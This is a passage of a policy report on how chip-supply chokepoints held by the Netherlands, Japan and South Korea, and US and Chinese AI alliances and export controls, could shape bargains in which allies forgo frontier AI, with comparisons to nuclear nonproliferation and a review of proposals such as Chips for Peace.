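Belgium was an exception in the early years. The Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo had the richest known uranium ore and provided most of the uranium for the first atomic bombs. In September 1944 the Belgian government gave the United States and Britain first claim on Congolese uranium for ten years. In return, Belgium received payment and a promise that it could take part on fair terms if the two countries used the ore to produce energy commercially.

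The McMahon Act, which had cut off Britain, also delayed fulfilment of the promise to Belgium. Belgium pressed its claim and in 1951 got an additional charge on each pound of ore to pay for its own nuclear research. A 1955 agreement gave it technical information and reactor fuel. By then the American government was paying high prices to prospectors in the western states, and new mines there, in Canada and in South Africa were ending American reliance on ore from the Congo. Belgium got help towards a civil nuclear industry, but its bargaining power lasted little more than a decade.

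EUV machines are harder to replace than uranium. A government can usually find more ore if it pays enough, but ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn EUV research into a machine that chipmakers could use for mass production.

### When a chokepoint becomes a bargaining chip

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks for payments, data or goods tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining the hub that most others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies concerned.

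SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, is based in Belgium. In 2012 the European Union ordered it to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. In 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again, although the EU opposed the new American sanctions. The United States could influence SWIFT because its member banks needed access to the dollar. The United States has similar influence over ASML's chipmaking machines because they contain American parts.

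A chokepoint gives an ally bargaining power only if the other side cannot find a substitute before the threat hurts it, and the ally can bear its own losses for that long. In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chipmaking materials, including photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. Despite Japan's large initial market share, South Korean factories adapted quickly enough to keep running. They used their stocks and found other sources, and the government subsidised domestic producers. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea collapsed, and Tokyo lifted the restrictions in 2023 without having won the dispute.

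Allies would lose heavily if they carried out such threats against the United States. ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe, according to IO+, and its EUV machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. Many of those machines are in Taiwanese and South Korean factories, so a Dutch embargo against the United States would harm other allies first. A South Korean embargo on memory would cut the tax revenue meant to fill the country's Future Fund.

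### The Dutch and Japanese export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their Chinese customers, so Washington needed both governments to adopt similar rules. The Dutch had kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China since 2019, after American pressure, and Washington now wanted them to restrict older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines as well.

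The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list that July, and the Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines from September. In October the United States extended its own rules to two older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories, on the ground that they contained American parts. A year later the Dutch government put both models under its own licensing system, so ASML had to apply to it for licences instead of to the US government.

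In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to chipmaking tools that foreign companies made with American technology and sold to certain Chinese factories. It exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The main visible reward for the Dutch and Japanese governments was keeping control of their own licensing. They may have received others privately. Both also had their own reasons to keep this equipment from China's armed forces, so their controls were not purely a concession.

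At first, the companies lost less than they had feared. Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy the machines that were still legal, and China accounted for over a third of ASML's machine sales in 2024. That leaves ASML exposed to the next round of restrictions. IO+ reports that Congress is adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would further limit ASML's DUV sales and servicing in China, and the Netherlands and France strongly oppose it.

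The allies had bargaining power in 2023 because American controls would have worked badly without them. They used it mostly to delay and shape the rules. Neither government is known to have asked for access to AI in return, though few people in early 2023 expected Washington to restrict models. The Diffusion Rule later put all the chokepoint holders, including Taiwan, in its top group, but not Poland. This suggests that a place in the supply chain mattered more than an alliance. But when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026, it did not exempt the countries that make the chips those models run on.

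### What Washington could withhold in return

Chip production depends on American technology at every stage. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all need machines from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most advanced chip design relies on American software. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 it used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers.

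South Korea's memory makers face an additional risk because they have large factories in China. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would revoke the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to those factories. It later replaced the permission with yearly approvals. If Seoul threatened to withhold high-bandwidth memory, Washington could respond by letting the next approval lapse.

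Rivalry among the suppliers also weakens their bargaining position. Counterpoint estimated that Samsung's share of HBM fell from 41% to 17% in the year to mid-2025, while SK Hynix and Micron gained. Customers would leave a supplier just as quickly if its government interrupted deliveries, and Micron would gladly replace it. The 1986 chip agreement similarly helped Samsung against Japanese firms. South Korea and Japan would have to act together to prevent this, and so far they have been more willing to cooperate with Washington than with each other.

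American protection also gives Washington leverage over the allies that supply chips. Taiwan has the largest share of chip manufacturing but no treaty that commits the United States to defend it, so it could hardly risk losing American arms supplies over access to a model. Japan and South Korea have such treaties, but they could lose the American troops stationed there. The Netherlands is in less immediate danger and has nuclear-armed neighbours, so it may be the freest to bargain.

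### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to organise the supply chain through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) lists the first seven signatories as Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. The text, published with the ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". Members support working together on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the State Department wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to apply pressure.

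The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and its government said it expected more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and help in keeping its leading role in chips (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU the same week (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* lists 24 signatories after the June summit, including Germany, Sweden, India and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan attends but is not on that list, and neither is France.

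France, Europe's loudest sceptic, described the initiative as an attempt to colonise the continent, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Others hoped to influence the rules from inside, since Europe makes too few advanced chips to manage alone. France and several other governments also asked whether membership would limit their freedom over export controls. The Commission replied that the declaration is not legally binding, as Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports. This protects members' freedom, but they also cannot hold the United States to anything in the text.

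The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it. The signatories call economic security fundamental to national security and agree to share the task of protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure such as ports and data networks. Five proposed working groups would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. The text uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", with a footnote for members that still say artificial intelligence.

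Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, according to The Tribune. By early December, no report had appeared that any of them had signed. The ten known signatories include the main suppliers of photoresist and memory, but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

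The benefits to partners are still small. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it offered up to $50 million for a system to check cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that any of the fund's money had been spent, and had found no recipient for the Panama project by mid-November. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, considers Pax Silica the best-placed initiative of its kind, but finds few tangible outcomes and warns that it will fail to keep countries away from China unless partners see clear benefits. At the San Francisco meeting, governments discussed what the working groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

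### Whether models are part of the exchange

Pax Silica nominally includes access to models. In the original declaration, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and it lists frontier models as an area for partnership. This promise is weak because it only commits members to try, and the declaration does not define "trusted partners". In the San Francisco Declaration, "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" appears only in the preamble. Neither declaration has a rule on notice before access is cut off.

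The EU and several European governments signed up in the week of the June summit, Axios notes, even as Washington's order against foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted their access to those models. When The National asked about this, a State Department representative answered that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Helberg said that caution over releases also protected friends and partners from attack. A separate EU-US dialogue, still being planned in July, was expected to cover both chip supply and frontier models, so Brussels may yet be able to trade one for the other.

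Neither declaration calls on members to forgo frontier AI, and the San Francisco text calls for "building trusted capabilities" across the participants. At the June summit, 35 countries signed another statement, on AI opportunity, and Helberg argued there that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction. Washington currently wants secure supplies from these countries, help in keeping technology from China, and customers. The EU's trade agreement with the United States includes the purchase of at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to Newswav.

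### What allies could demand, and for how long

A state that gave up nuclear weapons could threaten only to build them later, and that threat weakened as its scientists moved on to other work. If South Korea gave up frontier AI, it could threaten to withhold the memory that its factories would still produce and that American developers need every month. It could ask for each new model soon after release and tie its deliveries of high-bandwidth memory to that schedule. Japan could do the same with photoresist, which chipmakers cannot store for long. The Netherlands could ask to hold model weights in its own data centres before it approved the next shipment of chipmaking machines to Arizona, where TSMC is building factories.

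Such arrangements would make the guarantor lose something if it cut off access, which no ally under a nuclear guarantee could arrange. In the earlier worked example, the ally refused an offer worth 13.6 because developing frontier AI was worth 16. If its control of memory chip supply made access certain to last, the offer would be worth 15, and the guarantor would need to add only 1 unit of compensation instead of 2.4. But the same control helps the ally build its own models. In October 2025, at a time when such chips were scarce, Nvidia promised to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 processors, and a country that can obtain processors so easily has less reason to accept an offer.

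The threats also work at different speeds. A developer can shut off a model within hours. American chip designers would probably notice a stop in HBM deliveries within weeks. An embargo on new EUV machines would take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips, because the machines already installed would keep running as long as ASML serviced them. In a sudden crisis, an ally would therefore suffer before the United States did. The ally could shorten the delay by also stopping maintenance and spare parts, but this would damage its reputation with every customer.

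Allies' leverage from memory chips will probably fade soonest, since market shares can shift by tens of points in a year and Micron is expanding. TSMC is moving some of its production to the United States. In 2025 it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, and it expects about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be there when the factories are complete. Taiwan's government requires the company to keep its foreign factories at least a generation behind those at home, which preserves some of the island's importance. ASML's position is the most durable, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. If China succeeds in making its own EUV machines, Dutch export controls will be less useful to Washington, though American chipmakers will presumably still buy from ASML.

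Pax Silica could speed this up. Its members promise to reduce excessive dependencies by diversifying supply, and relying on a single company for 100% of a vital machine is an extreme case. According to The Tribune, they are also drawing up a joint list of critical technologies. That list would make a Dutch or Japanese decision to withhold exports a matter for the whole group.

An ally's promise to forgo frontier AI might last for decades, while its control of a chokepoint in the chip supply might last five or ten years. South Korea would therefore do better to promise restraint for three years at a time and renegotiate while Washington still needs its memory chips. A permanent promise would get it its best terms at the start but leave it little means of defending them once Micron or another supplier had caught up.

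## What the United States and China can each offer their partners

An ally that bargains with Washington over frontier AI can refuse its terms more easily if another country will supply good models. China is the only other large supplier, and its developers publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to copy. But China has promised to defend hardly any countries, so it has less than the United States to take away from a partner that ignores its wishes.

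### Who has promised to defend whom

The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) database, run by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues, classifies alliances by what their members promise. Members of a defence pact promise to help one another militarily against an attack. Members of weaker alliances promise only to consult, to stay neutral or not to attack one another.

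By that definition, the United States has defence pacts with the 31 other members of NATO and with Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand. The Rio Treaty of 1947 adds much of Latin America, which brings the total to about fifty. The exact total depends on whether one counts governments that have left the Rio Treaty or dispute their membership.

China has one defence pact, signed with North Korea in 1961. Its 2001 treaty with Russia provides for consultation if either country faces a threat, but not for military help. China has not promised to defend Pakistan either, though it supplied 81% of Pakistan's arms imports between 2020 and 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

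Washington could therefore tell Japan or Germany that American protection depends on their AI policy. Beijing could threaten to stop selling weapons to Pakistan, which would hurt, but it has no troops there to withdraw. Britain, France, Canada and South Korea also have American defence treaties, so Washington could set the same condition for most of the states that could plausibly train a frontier model. India and the United Arab Emirates are funding their own models but have no such treaty, so the United States, like China, can offer them only technology, money and arms.

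China's only defence pact is with North Korea, and it did little to restrain North Korea's nuclear programme. China accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade in most years, yet North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. Beijing voted for United Nations sanctions and cut its imports of North Korean coal, but it seems to have feared the regime's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. In 2024 North Korea also signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia, so a Chinese threat to abandon it would now be less effective.

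### Models, data centres and a new organisation

China's strongest offer is its open-weight models, which are good enough to matter to partners. In September 2026 the strongest American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reported scores of 46 for its own open-weight model, 45 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis had just revised its tests, so these scores are not comparable with the 47 that South Korea's Motif received in August.

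China is further behind in computing power. The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and no released Chinese model is estimated to have reached 10^26. American developers passed that figure in 2025.

The same shortage limits what China can build abroad. Chinese companies have long supplied developing countries with networks and data centres, often with state loans. In 2019, for example, Kenya agreed to have Huawei build a data centre and provide other digital services at Konza, a planned technology city, with about $170 million of cheap Chinese finance. But AI data centres need far more advanced chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Four months later, Nvidia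 promised to supply more than that to South Korea alone.

Beijing also offers training under its 2024 plan for developing countries, and it published a progress report on the plan in October 2026. Its newest offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The news site Arab48 (2026) also lists Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela as signatories. Brazil signed even though it belongs to the Rio Treaty, a defence pact that includes the United States.

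By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). At the members' first meeting, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). His request suggests that members had not yet received much of either. Apart from China and perhaps Russia, most of the members named in these reports have little prospect of training a frontier model.

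China does not ask WAICO members to limit their AI development. A foreign ministry spokesman said every country had the right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Beijing would struggle to ask a partner to forgo frontier AI without contradicting this position.

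### Beijing's draft export controls

In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent a month consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. The talks covered both open-weight models and models that companies keep on their own servers, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. Chinese officials worried that Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in Chinese software. Washington had barred foreigners from using Mythos weeks earlier.

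The report proved accurate on 16 October, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The controls would cover a model if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), or it ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

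The treatment depends on how a foreign user gets the model.

| How the foreign user gets a covered model | Under the October draft | What Beijing could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Through the Chinese company's servers | No export licence needed | Order the company to cut the user off |
| By downloading weights already published | Outside the controls | Nothing about existing copies |
| By downloading a new open-weight release | Automatic licence | Stop granting licences automatically |
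| From a copy installed in the user's own data centre | Licence needed | Refuse the licence |

Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a state media report, carries the ministry's assurance that open releases would get automatic licences and could go ahead once registered. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that a copy on foreign servers owned by the Chinese developer could also get an automatic licence. The controls were still a draft on 17 November, two days after the comment period ended, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). But since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting anything on the list.

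The draft is milder than the July report suggested. It may even speed up publication for a while because, as ChinaTalk points out, developers have a reason to release large models before the rules become final. In the longer run, the rules make it easier to sell foreign customers access to a server than to install a model in their data centres. Beijing might then also be able to switch off the model of a government that turned to Chinese suppliers after losing access to Anthropic.

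The ministry also promised WAICO members more help with technology exports for joint projects, according to a statement carried by the Chinese financial news site Yicai (2026). This is the closest Beijing has come to reserving access for a group of partners. Beijing could later attach conditions to membership, but so far a country only has to sign the founding agreement to join.

### What Chinese models do to the American offer

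Open weights give a state a better outside option, meaning what it can get if it turns down the American offer. In the earlier worked example, using the guarantor's model was worth 7 while access lasted, or 5.6 after allowing for a 20% chance of losing it. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model is worth 5. An ally with no substitute would lose 5.6 if Washington cut it off. An ally that could fall back on the Chinese model would value access at 6.6 (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5) and still have 5 after a cut-off, so it would lose only 1.6.

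The same model also makes giving up frontier AI less risky. Access is now worth 6.6 instead of 5.6, which raises the value of giving up frontier AI from 13.6 to 14.6. Developing it is worth 16, so the guarantor would have to add only 1.4 in compensation instead of 2.4.

If Washington lets allies keep Chinese models as a backup, its offer is easier to accept, but they lose less by breaking their promise. If it demands that they use only American models, it keeps its leverage but has to offer them more. China can offer most American allies no substitute for American protection, which is worth 8 in the example. As Chinese models improve, Washington would have to rely more on threatening to withdraw that protection, a threat it does not seem to have made even over Airbus.

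A Chinese model might be worth less than 5 to an ally. In early 2025 Australia, South Korea and Taiwan kept the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app off some or all government devices because it sent data to China. Running the model on domestic servers avoids that problem, but engineers cannot fully rule out hidden flaws, and a cyber-defence agency would hesitate to rely on a model from the country it is defending against.

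The value would also fall if Beijing withheld later versions. If the ally's copy were worth only 2 after a few years, losing American access would leave it 4 worse off. Businesses outside China already have to consider this risk. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes new uncertainty for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Alibaba models. They can keep running their current versions but do not know whether they will get the next ones.

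### American offers beyond Pax Silica

Washington has made several offers outside the Pax Silica supply-chain group. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of AI chips, cloud services, models and security software, with support from federal lending agencies. One stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by America's adversaries. In the order, he did not ask buyers to refrain from developing their own models.

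The newest offer comes from the Quad, a partnership of the United States, Australia, India and Japan. At a summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, its leaders approved an $85 million AI Accelerator to fund "trusted AI access, deployment, and technical assistance" across the Indo-Pacific (Mohan, *Quad leaders back $85 mn AI push*). Foreign ministers had first announced the scheme in Atlanta, according to a summary of the leaders' joint press release (Republic World, *Quad Leaders Oppose Unilateral Actions, Announce New Maritime Surveillance And Cybersecurity Initiatives*). Neither report mentions any condition on the recipients' own AI development.

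The sum is about a fortieth of what South Korea plans to spend on its frontier project, so it could not compensate a serious developer for stopping. It is better suited to competing with China for countries such as Indonesia, which has joined WAICO and would use AI without training frontier models. Japan and India, two of the Quad's four members, are funding their own models.

Trump has sent mixed signals about how much AI he wants to share. In Manila he called the scheme the "SI Accelerator", for super intelligence, and said countries that "share the same values and common interests" should lead the technology (SunStar's *Quad leaders discuss Indo-Pacific security, AI* (2026)). A year earlier he said the United States would not give Nvidia's most advanced chips to other people, but within weeks his Commerce Department approved sales of such chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United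 Arab Emirates.

### How Moscow restrained its allies

The United States used protection, and threats to withdraw it, to keep allies from building the bomb. The Soviet Union relied more on direct control. It kept troops in several Eastern European countries and sent them to crush governments that strayed, in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Soviet units kept custody of the nuclear warheads stationed in the region. Moscow also supplied fuel for its allies' power reactors and generally took the spent fuel back, so they could not extract plutonium from it.

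Moscow had much less influence where it had no troops. In 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb and help in making more. It withdrew the promise in 1959, partly because it was negotiating a test ban with the United States and distrusted Mao Zedong, and it recalled its advisers the next year. China had already learned a great deal, and it tested a bomb in 1964.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure, in return for a promise of power reactors. This resembled the inducement proposed for AI, since a state agreed to give up a weapon for access to a partner's technology. The reactors were never delivered, because North Korea had trouble paying and the Soviet Union collapsed in the early 1990s.

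### Whether both could restrain their partners

The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the test. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), argue that the whole treaty system rested on this kind of collusion between the superpowers.

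China could join a similar arrangement for AI without Soviet-style control over its partners. Most states that could train a frontier model are American allies, so Washington would do most of the persuading. Beijing would stop its developers from supplying a state that had broken its promise to Washington, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the Soviet Union helped to found in the 1970s, agree on what they will not export. The October controls would give Beijing the legal power to do this for new models.

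China seems to have little reason to agree. Moscow badly wanted to prevent a German bomb, and preferred American warheads in West Germany to German ones. Beijing might likewise prefer that Japan had no frontier AI of its own, but Japan would still use American models, which Beijing may fear more. Chinese companies would also lose customers, and open weights are one of China's few ways to win influence in countries that Washington protects.

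Both governments have a reason to keep hacking tools from criminals and terrorists. The October draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, and Washington cited similar dangers when it restricted Mythos. The two were also discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. An agreement not to publish or export models with strong hacking skills therefore seems much more likely than one to keep other countries from training frontier models.

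UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that in November China's ambassador invited the United States to join WAICO, which observers see as a rival to Pax Silica. If Washington accepted, it would join an organisation whose host says every country has a right to develop AI independently.

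## Proposed bargains and what they offer for restraint

No government has publicly offered an ally frontier AI in return for not building it, but since 2024 researchers have proposed several similar bargains, most of them modeled on nuclear treaties. Most would let a state keep training models under agreed rules rather than require it to forgo frontier AI completely.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI on their territory to common safety standards, sharing its benefits, especially with poorer members, and keeping advanced chips, cloud computing and dangerous model weights away from states outside the group.

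A member would give up the freedom to train frontier models without safety rules and to sell chips to any buyer. South Korea could join, continue its national frontier project and keep its producer gains, so nobody would have to compensate it. But a guarantor that wanted fewer countries at the frontier would gain very little.

In return, members could choose among subsidised use of models, help with adapting them, computing power to run them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect chips and weights and then leave with them, so the benefits have to withstand a member's defection. The easiest safeguard is to let the provider switch them off, which is what allies have feared since June 2026. He suggests procedures to stop powerful members from acting alone, but does not work out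 their details.

### Chips and a joint project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which an international agency would check whether each country regulates frontier AI properly. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced AI chips in large numbers, though the others would regain access once they complied. Stockpiling would not help them for long, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months.

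Belfield thinks cutting off a country's chips would need active cooperation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The threat would therefore work best on countries that make none of the equipment, such as the United Arab Emirates. It would be much weaker against South Korea, which makes memory for the chips it would lose.

His second proposal comes closer to forgoing frontier AI. The United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly build enormous computing clusters, which Belfield expects to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The newest chips would go first to this partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. Governments would not have to ban other frontier projects, because those projects would run short of chips and have a reason to join. Companies outside the partnership could still train smaller models.

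Allies would contribute money, chips, engineers and electricity. In return, their citizens could use the partnership's models through its servers, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could hold the weights, adapt them and sell access at home. Licensing would give an ally some of the gains from producing AI as well as from using it. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter, whose foreign partners fall into three tiers reflecting financial contribution, access to the technology and place in the queue. He also notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

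Washington would make the decisions after consulting the allies, and the clusters would be on American soil. An ally could withdraw its money and engineers but could not take the computers with it. Belfield thinks allies could gain some leverage by threatening to start a rival project that combined Dutch machines, East Asian chips, British and Canadian engineers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. He doubts they would carry out the threat, because the East Asian allies need American protection against China.

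Belfield ranks his partnership ahead of private and national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement. The plan also assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power, but Motif's cheap model suggests that an ally could stay only a little behind the frontier without the partnership's chips.

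### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Some writers on AI governance distinguish between sharing benefits and sharing power. Money, new medicines or monitored use of a model make a state better off without much changing its strength relative to the provider, while model weights, offensive weapons or a veto over training runs do change it. The two categories overlap, since a very large payment that nobody can take back also makes the recipient stronger. On this view, benefits might persuade a state to adopt safety rules, but the United States might have to share power to persuade it to give up an advanced AI programme.

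In Belfield's partnership, server access would be a benefit, while licensed weights would give partners a share of power. West Germany's seat in the Nuclear Planning Group was in between, since it gave the country a say but no veto.

The United States could also offer protection, including its nuclear umbrella. This would be new only to states without an American defence treaty, such as the United Arab Emirates. In the Emirati case, Washington would accept the risk of a war in the Gulf to stop a programme that has not yet produced a competitive model.

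Compensating states for forgoing frontier AI also gives them a reason to pursue it, since a government might speed up its AI programme to get a better offer. Britain's hydrogen bomb similarly helped it to get American warhead designs.

### Sabotage and hardware

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats to prevent any state from using AI to dominate the others. It argues that rivals would sabotage such an attempt by secretly degrading training runs, hacking data centres or, at the extreme, bombing them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that gave up its bid for dominance would avoid sabotage and could continue with ordinary AI. Later, in calmer conditions, countries might develop superintelligence slowly under international supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing".

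This theory is about rivals, but it also matters to allies. A frontier data centre in Japan could become a Chinese target, which would give Japan a reason to leave frontier AI to the United States. Japan could also ask Washington to treat sabotage of the data centre as an attack on Japan, which would widen extended deterrence. Sabotage would do little for an ally against a guarantor that broke its promise, because the ally would still need the guarantor's protection.

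Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine how chips could make promises more reliable. Each AI chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had computed or block computations that broke agreed rules. A guarantor could then put a model on an ally's chips that the ally could use privately but not copy or strip of its safeguards, and that the guarantor could not take back. This would remove the main drawback of giving allies the weights. However, the technology is still a proposal, and governments would have to trust the chips' design and supervise their production.

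Such chips might also help a state promise that its AI work would not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, for example by producing a near-perfect missile defence. States under a nuclear umbrella would benefit too, since their protection depends on the guarantor's deterrent. Aarne and Petrie think this promise would be extremely hard to verify, because inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the states that had relied on the promise would be far behind. They might therefore prefer to demand shared models or a veto while they still had leverage.

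Aarne and Petrie also model whether two rival blocs would stick to an agreement to limit AI. They suppose that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the current balance of power, and that the first bloc to defect has a 75% chance of winning. A perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both in the agreement.

If, for simplicity, losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a 75% chance of a win worth 1.5 times the current balance makes defecting worth 1.125 times that balance, and an 11% risk of catastrophe cancels the gain. But the United States would be ahead of an ally that had stopped training. If Washington put its chance of winning at 95%, it would take a risk of about 30% to restrain it.

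### Leaving an agreement

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a limit on AI should end. The paper assumes that NATO members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the cap. Members could then extend the agreement by two years or end it.

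A member could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because companies have built a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need to react if an outsider started one. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice but no reason, and Japan withdrew under those terms.

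Four months' notice of the guarantor's withdrawal would be too short for an ally with no frontier programme, even if the ally could finish a data centre in that time. The guarantor should therefore give longer notice than the ally does.

### Build together, or do not build

An Oxford blueprint proposes that middle-sized economies pool their resources and develop advanced AI together, whereas Leicht and Röttger would mostly have them negotiate access to American models. Joint development would let these economies keep the gains from producing AI and avoid relying on an American promise, but they would have to pay for a project that might fail.

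CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government support useful AI applications abroad "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning large national computing clusters for frontier AI. This could work as Polaris did in Britain. It would be much easier to negotiate than a formal renunciation, but an ally could change its mind at any time.

| Proposal | What the state gives up | What it receives | Who can withdraw what | Answer to lost producer gains |
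|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Training without safety rules, free chip exports | Use of models, computing power, training or cash | The group can cut off chips and models | Companies keep training |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Training without safety rules | The newest chips | Members can stop chip sales and resume them | Companies keep training |
| US-led partnership | Eventually, a separate frontier project | Model access, perhaps weights | Washington can limit access, and allies can withdraw resources | A share of the work and sales |
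| Deterrence by sabotage | A bid for dominance | Freedom from sabotage | Rivals can carry out the threat | Ordinary AI continues |
| Hardware guarantees | Training that breaks agreed rules | Model copies that nobody can recall, or a veto | Depends on the rules in the chips | Depends on what states share |
| Limit on computing power | Training above the limit | The same restraint from others | A member can leave on four months' notice | Companies keep training below the limit |
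| Joint project without the United States | Money, perhaps American goodwill | Its own frontier model | Partners can withdraw their resources | The partners keep the gains |

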